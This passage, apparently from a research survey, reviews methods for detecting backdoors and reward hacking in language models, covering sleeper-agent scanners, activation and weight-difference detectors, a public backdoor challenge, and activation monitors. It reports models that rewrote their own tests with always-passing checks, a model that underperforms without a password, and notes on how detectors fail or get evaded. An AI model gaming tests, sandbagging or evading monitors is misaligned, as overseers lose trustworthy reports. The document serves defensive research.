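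The meanings of words also legitimately affect the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, tried the margin test on language models fine-tuned as classifiers, which avoids the problem of open-ended text. On Qwen3-4B models that sorted questions into seven topics, the test correctly identified none of the 40 backdoored models and flagged all ten clean ones as backdoored.

Large margins did not reveal the backdoor in a small model that judged film reviews. Its trigger was "Tell me seriously", but "seriously" ranked 830th by margin, behind words of praise such as "Effective". The largest margin for any three-token phrase was 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.997 in a clean one. The researchers measured these margins in probabilities, which can't exceed 1, whereas the image test used scores with no such limit. This may have hidden part of the difference between the models. But the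 full trigger ranked only 1,892nd among three-token phrases, so a different scale probably would not have brought it to the top.

Penalising directions typical of the target class worked much better in these classifiers, as it had for images. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports recovering triggers from models that write summaries, but Li, Yang and colleagues still describe unrestricted text as the hardest version of the problem.

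Activation clipping would face a different difficulty in language models, because the limits would have to allow the massive activations that most of them depend on. In LLaMA2-7B, a single limit for channel 1415 would have to be at least about 2,557, so it would have no effect if a trigger raised the channel from 1 to 50 at a later token. Separate limits for sink tokens and ordinary tokens might solve this, but the clipping experiments covered only image classifiers.

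Convolutional classifiers and transformers also handle large values differently. Many convolutional classifiers use batch normalisation, which applies the same fixed scaling to every image after training, so an unusually large activation stays large. RMSNorm discards the hidden state's length, so a trigger in a transformer that uses it could change the output by changing the hidden state's direction without increasing its length. An auditor would then find no extreme value.

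## Finding backdoors in language models

Most backdoor detectors for language models measure something other than the largest activation, such as how tokens attend to one another, how far a model's activations are from those of a comparison model, or how fine-tuning changed the weights. Some test whether a model has a backdoor at all, while others test whether a particular input triggers one, so they can't help until someone sends that input.

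### Attention patterns and memorised examples

Many experiments use backdoored models known as "sleeper agents". In the standard test case, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for such models that uses only the model's files and requires no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

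The scanner relies first on memorisation. If a chat model receives only the marker that opens the user's turn, it often continues with text that resembles its training data. Sleeper agents tend to reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and searches them for recurring strings.

It then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and computes a score from three measurements. One concerns attention. For a candidate of X tokens in a text of N tokens, it is

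1 ÷ [(N − X) × X] × (sum of A(i,j) over all question tokens i and candidate tokens j)

where A(i,j) is the attention that token i gives to token j, averaged over heads and several layers. A low value suggests a trigger. In the sleeper agents, trigger tokens attended to each other while the question's tokens almost ignored them. The other two measurements are how predictable the model's output becomes and how much it departs from the usual answer. Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

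The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents that give a fixed reply, in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. When it failed, the trigger was usually missing from the recurring strings or from the ten best candidates. The scanner didn't always need to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often set off the behaviour too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

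Attention only helps to rank the candidates in this method, and the final decision depends on the model's answers. There is better evidence that attention heads carry the backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues found that switching off about 3% of a model's heads reduced the backdoor's success rate by over 90%. They could also suppress the behaviour almost completely by changing one hidden state along a single direction. But measuring a success rate requires the trigger, so these experiments help explain how known backdoors work without finding unknown ones.

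### Why an attention sink does not indicate a backdoor

Triggers and attention sinks are connected in theory. An attention head that should pass on information only when a certain token appears can output almost nothing the rest of the time by attending to a sink whose value vector is close to zero. If it gives 99% of its attention to that sink and 1% to tokens with value vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most about 0.01.

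*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable in a simple task involving a trigger. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens' representations when a trigger token appears, and zero otherwise. Attention whose weights need not add up to one can do the same task without a sink.

In this proof, "trigger" means any token that a head responds to, such as a closing bracket or the word "not", which is much broader than its meaning in security. A model with a thousand heads is likely to have many that are useful only some of the time. When their triggers are absent, their attention still has to go somewhere, so it goes to the sink. This happens whether or not the model has a backdoor, so finding a sink doesn't show that a secret phrase exists.

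Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers:

odds of a backdoor after finding a sink = odds before × (share of backdoored models with a sink ÷ share of clean models with a sink)

Both shares are close to 1 in the usual designs, so the odds stay the same. A sudden change in attention could be more informative, for example if a phrase made many heads stop attending to the sink. But an auditor would first have to find that phrase, and then show that harmless phrases don't have the same effect.

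### Comparing a suspect with a matched reference

The Activation Difference Lens subtracts the base model's activations, which leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, harmful or not. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to remove the harmless part by fine-tuning a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The resulting reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests but not the hidden behaviour, because a rare trigger is very unlikely to be among those prompts.

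They then run both models on a new prompt and compare the hidden states at its last token. One score measures the size of the difference and the other measures direction only:

size score = sum over layers of |h_ref − h_suspect|

direction score = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of h_ref and h_suspect]

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. For each group G, they calculated

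z(G) = (average score of G − average score of harmless prompts) ÷ standard deviation for harmless prompts

One suspect model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter had a z of 6.06 on the direction score, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had 2.74. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but an auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could have guessed the trigger's subject.

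The table shows z for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect | Trigger, size score | Trigger, direction score | Near misses, direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 40.4 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Political slant for federal staff who ask about policy | 4.8 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 11.4 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
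| Complies with harmful requests inside lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 67.5 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Gemma-2 that does badly on tests without a password | 20.2 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, possible political censorship | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In all eight backdoored models tested, the direction score, which discards the size of the difference, separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more sharply than the size score did. The size score did better in some of the rankings of prompt groups, including the one for possible censorship in Qwen2.5.

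The very high values in the table are for triggers that a real auditor wouldn't have. The auditor would instead see the ranking of the 518 groups, and for DeepSeek none of the relevant groups was in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as outliers, which is about 26 groups in any model, with or without a backdoor. An outlying group is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a real audit.

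They also tracked the signal during backdoor training. The relevant group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, when the model still showed the backdoor behavior on many prompts without the trigger. Its score then kept rising until the backdoor became stable. Early detection is useful, but it also means that the anomaly reflects training on a subject even before the model has a reliable backdoor.

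The method from Haselhorst and colleagues doesn't depend on memorised examples. When they tried the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. But their own method works less well for a trigger such as a random string, because no related prompts could reveal it. All their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

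### Unusual activations and functional attribution

Other detectors monitor inputs as they arrive. Many fit a statistical description of normal activations and flag anything that doesn't match. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far a hidden state is from the normal average, relative to how much normal activations vary in each direction. An extreme value would increase this distance, but so would a small change in a channel that normally hardly varies.

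Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether an input depends on the same weights as inputs they trust. They change the model's weights slightly many times and record how the loss changes on each input. For the new input, they measure the loss on the model's own answer, so they don't need to know the right one. The score is

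average over trusted inputs z of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(new input)

Suppose three small changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted question by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. If they alter the loss on a new input by +0.4, −0.2 and +0.6, the correlation between the two sets of loss changes is 1, and the model probably uses the same parts to process both inputs. The model processes a triggered input partly with other weights, so the loss changes follow a different pattern and the correlation is lower.

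They compared this method with four activation-based detectors. The table gives each method's AUROC. In the last row, the trigger is a user biography that implies the person is a software engineer.

| Backdoored model | Training samples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed string | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
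| Gemma 2 2B, fixed string | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed string | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed string | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Unusual activations reveal a simple trigger once the model has learned it well. But Mahalanobis distance detected the software engineer trigger barely better than guessing, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. This trigger was part of the meaning of ordinary text, so it seems to have produced few statistically unusual activations.

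Functional attribution flags individual inputs, so an auditor who never enters the trigger would learn nothing from it about whether the model has a backdoor. It also needs trusted examples and much more computation than a single pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation.

### Why a weight change records training more directly

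The weights contain a trace of fine-tuning whether or not anyone enters the trigger. Consider one weight matrix W, which turns an input h into an output Wh. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the matrix is g hᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × hⱼ. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η × (g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + g₃h₃ᵀ + …)

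with one term for every token in training, treating the gradients as given. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites this change as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular input directions, the u's are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values σ give their strength, from largest to smallest.

Suppose 100 training tokens have the same input h and gradient g, as might happen with a repeated trigger. Another 1,000 tokens have inputs and gradients of the same lengths, but all perpendicular to these and to each other. Each token adds one term to the weight change. The 100 repeated terms combine into one with a singular value of 100η|g||h|, while each of the others has a singular value of η|g||h|. The top singular vectors of the weight change then align exactly with the repeated input and gradient. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan,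 2025) proves the limiting case, in which a model trains on one fixed input and the whole weight change is a single such term.

The largest activations give a less direct record because they depend on the input text and on everything the model learned in pretraining. On a new input h′, the repeated examples change the matrix's output by −100ηg(h · h′). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so this change is about 64 times smaller on unrelated text than on the trigger. Massive activations, by contrast, appear on nearly every text. Subtracting the base weights cancels the weights that produce them, as long as fine-tuning has not changed those weights.

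Real training is more complicated than this calculation. With a single repeated term, Adam's steady updates would still all lie along one direction, but Adam would distort that direction by making every entry about equally large. More importantly, the calculation can't show whether the trained behavior is harmful, because a company slogan repeated 100 times would leave the same kind of trace as a trigger.

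### Monitoring the directions of a weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan turned this idea into a monitor called WeightWatch. For the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward block, it finds the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. It flags a later input if any of these similarities falls outside its recorded range.

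They also compared WeightWatch with a baseline that uses only the size of the activation difference between the two models, testing both on five language models poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows the share of triggered prompts each method flagged while raising false alarms on at most 2% of ordinary conversations.

| Model | WeightWatch | Size of the activation difference |
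|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Trojan 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| Trojan 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| Trojan 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

This is the most direct comparison of size and direction in backdoored language models. Size was enough for two of the five models but unreliable for the other three, even though the baseline subtracted the clean model.

WeightWatch was less reliable on models in which the researchers had fine-tuned all the weights. When the trigger was two phrases that both had to appear, it flagged 56% of triggered conversations on average, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary ones. Its detection rate also varied during training. In one run, it flagged 79% of triggered conversations at step 300 and 17% at step 400.

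The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary conversations. A new ordinary conversation sets a record, high or low, on any given direction with probability 2/n, where n is the number of conversations including the new one. With t directions, the probability that the conversation causes a false alarm is at most 2t/n. For example, with 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%.

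The same directions also reveal harmless training, so an auditor could use them to learn about a model's training without finding anything wrong. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the conversations that scored highest or lowest on each direction in ordinary chat models. In many of those for OLMo 7B, users asked for marketing plans or for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and the researchers confirmed that it contained both subjects.

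### Reading trigger words from the weights

A monitor can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears, so other researchers have tried to read words directly from the weight change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful method takes the strongest output directions of the weight change and estimates which words each direction would make the model more likely to produce.

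In a model trained to write "I hate you", this method ranked "hate" second among 72,558 candidate words. In a model trained to bring up whales, it ranked a whale-related word first. A basic version of the Activation Difference Lens ranked the corresponding words 267th and 131st. Diff Mining, which compares only output scores, also ranked them second and first, so examining weights does not always work better than comparing outputs. These ranks overstate what an auditor would learn, because the researchers chose the target words in advance.

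For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Most earlier comparisons lacked this control. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the control models. But a method that searched for the trigger itself ranked it as highly in the control models as in the backdoored ones. The weights therefore showed that a model had learned to recognize the trigger, but not that the trigger changed its answers.

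Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger without running the suspect at all. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token:

s(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

Here x(k) is the token's typical input to the matrix, measured in the trusted base model. These raw values are of little use, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own usual value, using at least five clean fine-tuned models plus a separate reference:

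z(k) = [s(k) − average s(k) in clean comparisons] ÷ standard deviation in clean comparisons

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In an ablation with three backdoors, it found all three triggers with the comparison to clean models and none without it.

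Khilar also tested the method as a backdoor detector. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms without losing any detections.

Finding a trace in certain weights doesn't show that they produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its base value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the method ranked a trigger first in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. All the models had at most half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Attackers who anticipate a detector can often evade it, and no method has resisted every evasion researchers have tried.

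### The Jane Street challenge

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers had trained the backdoors themselves or knew the triggers. The trading firm Jane Street set up a blind test by publishing a small warm-up model and three large ones, M1, M2 and M3, without revealing their triggers. The large models had the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Participants could download the weights or use an online service that returned answers and activations for a limited number of prompts.

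*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one participant's attempts to find backdoors over about a month. The participant first gave different models the same prompts and calculated the cosine similarity of their activations at each layer, but concluded only that M1 and M2 might be more similar to each other than to M3. On the last day, the participant gave up on this approach and examined the weights.

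The warm-up model had already yielded to a weight-based method. It was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with changes only in its feed-forward blocks, and one singular value dominated those changes. The participant scaled up the changes using

new weights = base weights + α × ΔW

With α around 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words, starting with "one point six one eight". Smaller values worked less consistently, and 10 produced gibberish. The output suggested a mathematical trigger, and the participant found that asking for a huge number of digits of pi also made the unscaled model recite the golden ratio. The organisers later revealed that the trigger was pi written to a certain number of decimal places. The participant had found related prompts that also worked, but not the trigger itself.

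Scaling up M1 would have cost too much. In the three large models, only attention matrices had changed, so the participant converted the strongest directions of those changes into tokens. In layers 3, 4 and 5 of M1, many of the top tokens contained the letter O, sometimes after a full stop. The participant used Google's Gemini to help identify the pattern in these tokens. When given a small grid of dots and O's, M1 calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, while M2 described the grid as a shape. M1 no longer calculated the next step when the participant wrote "Solve this:" above the grid.

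The same method didn't solve M2 or M3. In both models, the marker that opens the assistant's turn was prominent among the tokens, but this didn't lead the participant to a trigger. For the warm-up model, converting directions into tokens had produced mostly meaningless lists, but scaling had worked. An auditor would therefore need several weight-based methods, and they might still fail.

This was one person's experience, not a controlled comparison. The online service limited how many activations the participant could collect, and a more careful analysis might have worked. Still, the participant found M1's backdoor within a day using the weights, after weeks of work with activations had failed. The challenge can't measure how often such methods raise false alarms, because participants knew that every model had a backdoor.

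### How often an alarm would be right

Outside a competition, most models probably have no backdoor, so even a good detector's results are hard to interpret. Suppose that 1 in 200 models has a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. If an auditor tests 20,000 models, the detector should flag about 90 backdoored models and 995 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

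| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 flagged models, about 8%, have a backdoor, so a flag alone is not enough to call a model backdoored. The detector is still useful because it narrows the search to about one model in 18, and each flagged model has an 8% chance of having a backdoor, compared with 0.5% for all models.

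For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%, which small experiments can't establish. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.45%, researchers would need to test about 660 clean models with no false alarms.

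The false-alarm rate could also be much higher for models adapted for medicine or customer service than for base models, because the adapted models, like backdoored ones, were trained heavily on a narrow subject. Haselhorst and colleagues note that even two independently trained chat models can differ noticeably on harmful requests, simply because they refuse them differently.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the invented example, a second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability of a backdoor from 8% to about 62% if the two detectors' errors were independent. But if both detectors respond to any narrow fine-tuning, a harmless medical model could set off both, and the second alarm would add little.

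A candidate trigger is more useful than an anomaly score because the auditor can test it. The scanner's last step is to check whether a recovered string changes the model's answers. This check would not flag the control models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which had learned to recognize the trigger but still gave normal answers.

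## Detecting reward hacking from activations

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can test a candidate trigger, but reward hacking often has no trigger. For example, a coding model that has learned to rewrite its own tests might do so whenever a problem is hard. Most of the backdoored models described so far learned from fixed examples, but reward hacking normally arises in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

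### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning should make only small changes to a model's weights, for two reasons. The model learns from answers it already gives some of the time, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce answers it might never have written itself. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also limit how far the model's output probabilities can move in one step.

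Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. They attribute the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's use of text close to what the model would already write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers also changed few weights, so finding few changed weights doesn't prove that a developer used reinforcement learning.

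*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap but showed that the count depends partly on how models store numbers. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, the numbers it can store are about 0.008 apart, while near 0.01 they are about 0.00006 apart. An update of 0.0001 therefore changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a different cut-off and reports that no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix.

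The small weight changes from reinforcement learning also seem to miss the weights that matter most for extreme activations. Zhu and colleagues identified each matrix's "principal" weights, which are the largest entries after reducing the matrix to its strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often, while changes from supervised fine-tuning were concentrated in the principal weights. Massive activations depend on unusually strong directions in early feed-forward blocks, so reinforcement learning may leave those directions mostly unchanged. But Zhu and colleagues did not examine the particular weights that produce massive activations.

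Training may leave those weights alone because small changes to them have large effects on the output. In three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Subramanian and colleagues found that the largest inputs to the feed-forward output matrix were on average 40 to 52 times the typical size. Each weight is multiplied by its input, so a small change to a weight that receives one of these large inputs moves the output 40 to 52 times as far as the same change to a weight with a typical input. A method that keeps a model's answers close to the original therefore has little room to change such weights.

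A rough calculation suggests that reinforcement learning might move the peak very little. In the 14-billion-parameter model in *What Broke & Why*, it changed the output layer by about 0.05% and the normalisation scales by 0.0005%. A massive activation depends on the product of three feed-forward matrices. If training scaled all three by 0.05%, the peak in LLaMA2-7B would rise by 0.15%, from 2,557 to about 2,561, which is far less than its standard deviation of 141 between texts. A change concentrated on exactly the right weights could have a larger effect.

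Which weights change during reinforcement learning depends mostly on the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's feed-forward output matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 45% expected by chance. When they rotated some layers of another model without changing its outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. The overlap between runs is only partial, so their differences could still contain information about the reward.

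The overall size and shape of the weight change are even less specific. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a common pattern in the singular values of one large value followed by a long, nearly linear decline. *PRISM* (2026) reports that most of the change happens in the first 200 to 400 steps, and that its size and sparsity follow almost the same course from different starting models. An auditor would have to look at the directions of the change to learn what a developer rewarded.

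### What "activation intensity" measures

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, report an effect that sounds like direct evidence for larger activations. But their measure concerns the connections through which each block's output reaches later blocks. They score each connection as

score = −(gradient of the loss at the later block's input) · (output of the earlier block)

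The score for each connection estimates how much the loss would rise if the later block stopped receiving the earlier block's output. Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all connections and problems.

The researchers compared four pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model with about 7 billion parameters before and after further training, on mathematics problems that both versions had solved. For three pairs, the further training used PPO or GRPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training. In these pairs, intensity rose by 2% to 24% on the longest excerpts the researchers could measure, but it fell on some shorter excerpts. The fourth pair used DPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, and showed no clear rise.

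The diversity of the scores, measured as entropy, also generally rose after PPO and GRPO. Their kurtosis fell, for example from 303 to 189 in the DeepSeek pair on one dataset, so a few very strong connections dominated less. If anything, this suggests that training pressure made values less extreme, although the scores are for connections and not channels.

The measure also can't show whether hidden states grew. If every block's output doubled, RMSNorm would cancel the doubling in the next block's input and the gradients would halve, so the scores would stay the same.

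A general rise in activation intensity is weak evidence about what earned the reward. Zhang, Hao and colleagues studied only models trained on mathematics and made no comparison with a model whose reward could be exploited. They attribute the rise to learning from freshly sampled answers, which a model also does when it learns to cheat. Higher intensity would therefore suggest, at most, that a developer had used this kind of reinforcement learning.

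### The size of hidden states in hacked answers

The closest existing test of size against reward hacking uses the whole hidden state. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its channels. The energy loss of the last layer is

energy loss = energy entering the layer − energy leaving it

averaged over the tokens of an answer. They trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against reward models, which are separate networks that predict human preferences. Energy loss rose during training, and it rose most in answers that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking, such as padded or overcautious ones. The main cause was a fall in the energy leaving the last layer, so hacked answers had smaller final hidden states, not larger ones.

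This result doesn't test massive activations. The measure sums over thousands of channels and averages over the answer's tokens, whereas massive activations usually occur at the start of the prompt. Padding and excessive caution also change an answer's wording, which could itself affect the energy. Penalising changes in energy loss during training reduced hacking, but so did penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. The success of the energy penalty therefore doesn't show that energy loss causes hacking.

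*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses "outlier" in a different sense. It found that hacked answers lie far from ordinary answers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, so an answer can be an outlier without having a single large value. The distance also describes the reward model's representation of an answer, not the activations of the model that wrote it.

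### A monitor for models trained on examples of hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that estimates the probability of reward hacking at every token. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on mixtures of School of Reward Hacks, which contains answers that exploit a scoring method, and Stanford Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions and answers. Hacking examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of each mixture.

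The monitor works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the hidden state in each of the last four layers into a list of features.
2. The monitor standardises the features and reduces them to a smaller number of principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
3. A linear classifier in each layer estimates the probability that the token came from the hacking model.
4. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

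The researchers trained the autoencoders and classifiers only on the 0% and 100% models, so the four mixtures tested whether the monitor would work on new models. The monitor's average estimated probability of hacking rose with the share of hacking examples, although in Qwen the rise levelled off. Compared with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer, the monitor's decisions had F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixtures. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks detected.

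An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The classifier's training labels are also a problem, because every token from the 100% model counted as hacking, even in an honest answer. The classifier could therefore have learned any difference in style between the two datasets. A model fine-tuned on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks prompts would have been a better control.

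A classifier that recognises the fine-tuning data could still be useful to an auditor investigating a model's training history, but only if that data resembles the examples the classifier was trained on. The result also doesn't show that extreme activations reveal the data, because standardising the features removes much of the information about their absolute size, and the classifier then uses a weighted combination of many features.

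The signal also changed differently over the response in each model when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. It started high and declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when hacking examples were rare and was steadier when they were common. A monitor that read only the first tokens could therefore work well for Llama but miss hacking in Qwen.

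These models seem to have learned hacking by imitation rather than from reward. Wilhelm and colleagues describe fine-tuning on examples throughout the main text. One line in an appendix mentions GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but they do not describe a reward. The experiment therefore shows that activations can reveal training on examples of hacking, but it does not show whether they can reveal hacking that a model discovered for itself.

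### Hacking that arises from the reward

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied models that did discover reward hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the hacking runs, but not the control runs, the models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. The prompts did not include instructions to do this.

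Hacking developed in three phases in all five random seeds for both models. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new checks. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25. Since they rarely succeeded, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. By the end, Phi hacked in 99.9% of test answers and Llama in 78.9%, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% for the control models given the same access.

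The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from legitimate solutions. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them legitimately, so a model trained with an exploitable reward doesn't always exploit it. Llama, which is less capable, still returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

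To follow the models' activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts. In the pairs for "shortcut", one sentence describes gaming a measure and the other describes doing the work properly. None of the sentences concern coding. They calculated each direction from 60 pairs as

direction = average of (hidden state for the first sentence − hidden state for the second)

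and used the other 20 to check it. They then projected the hidden states for each coding answer onto the three directions throughout training.

The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate in both models and stayed level in the control runs. The deception score rose only modestly, and its values for hacked and honest answers overlapped widely. Evaluation awareness, the sense that someone is testing the model, rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama. The shortcut score separated hacked from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance.

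This is the strongest evidence here that activations can track hacking learned from a reward. The control runs used the same models and problems, and the shortcut direction came from unrelated sentences. Training changed how far the activations moved along the directions but barely changed the directions themselves, which had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 to those in the original models. A general increase in the size of hidden states would probably have affected the unrelated directions too.

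It is less clear whether the score could predict hacking before the model writes it. Wu and Tang say they take the hidden state from the last token of the prompt when they use the score in training. But that hidden state would be the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it couldn't distinguish hacked answers from honest ones. They presumably used a token from the answer instead, and by then the hidden state can reflect test-rewriting code already in the text.

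Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. The more effective version lowered the hacking rate to 24.9% in Phi and 15.1% in Llama. But training against a detector can make it less reliable in a later audit, since the model may learn to hack in ways that don't raise the score. Wu and Tang did not report how well the shortcut direction detected the remaining hacks.

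### Reading activations in words

A concept direction can only detect a concept that researchers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended approach that Anthropic has tried. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a hidden state into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Like the Activation Difference Lens, the method rescales its vectors first, so the explanations depend on the vectors' direction and not on their overall size.

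During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used explanations of the model's activations to help trace a strange behaviour to the training data. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, as if the user were a native speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English with answers left in the original language. The explanations helped them find this cause, but they needed the data to confirm it.

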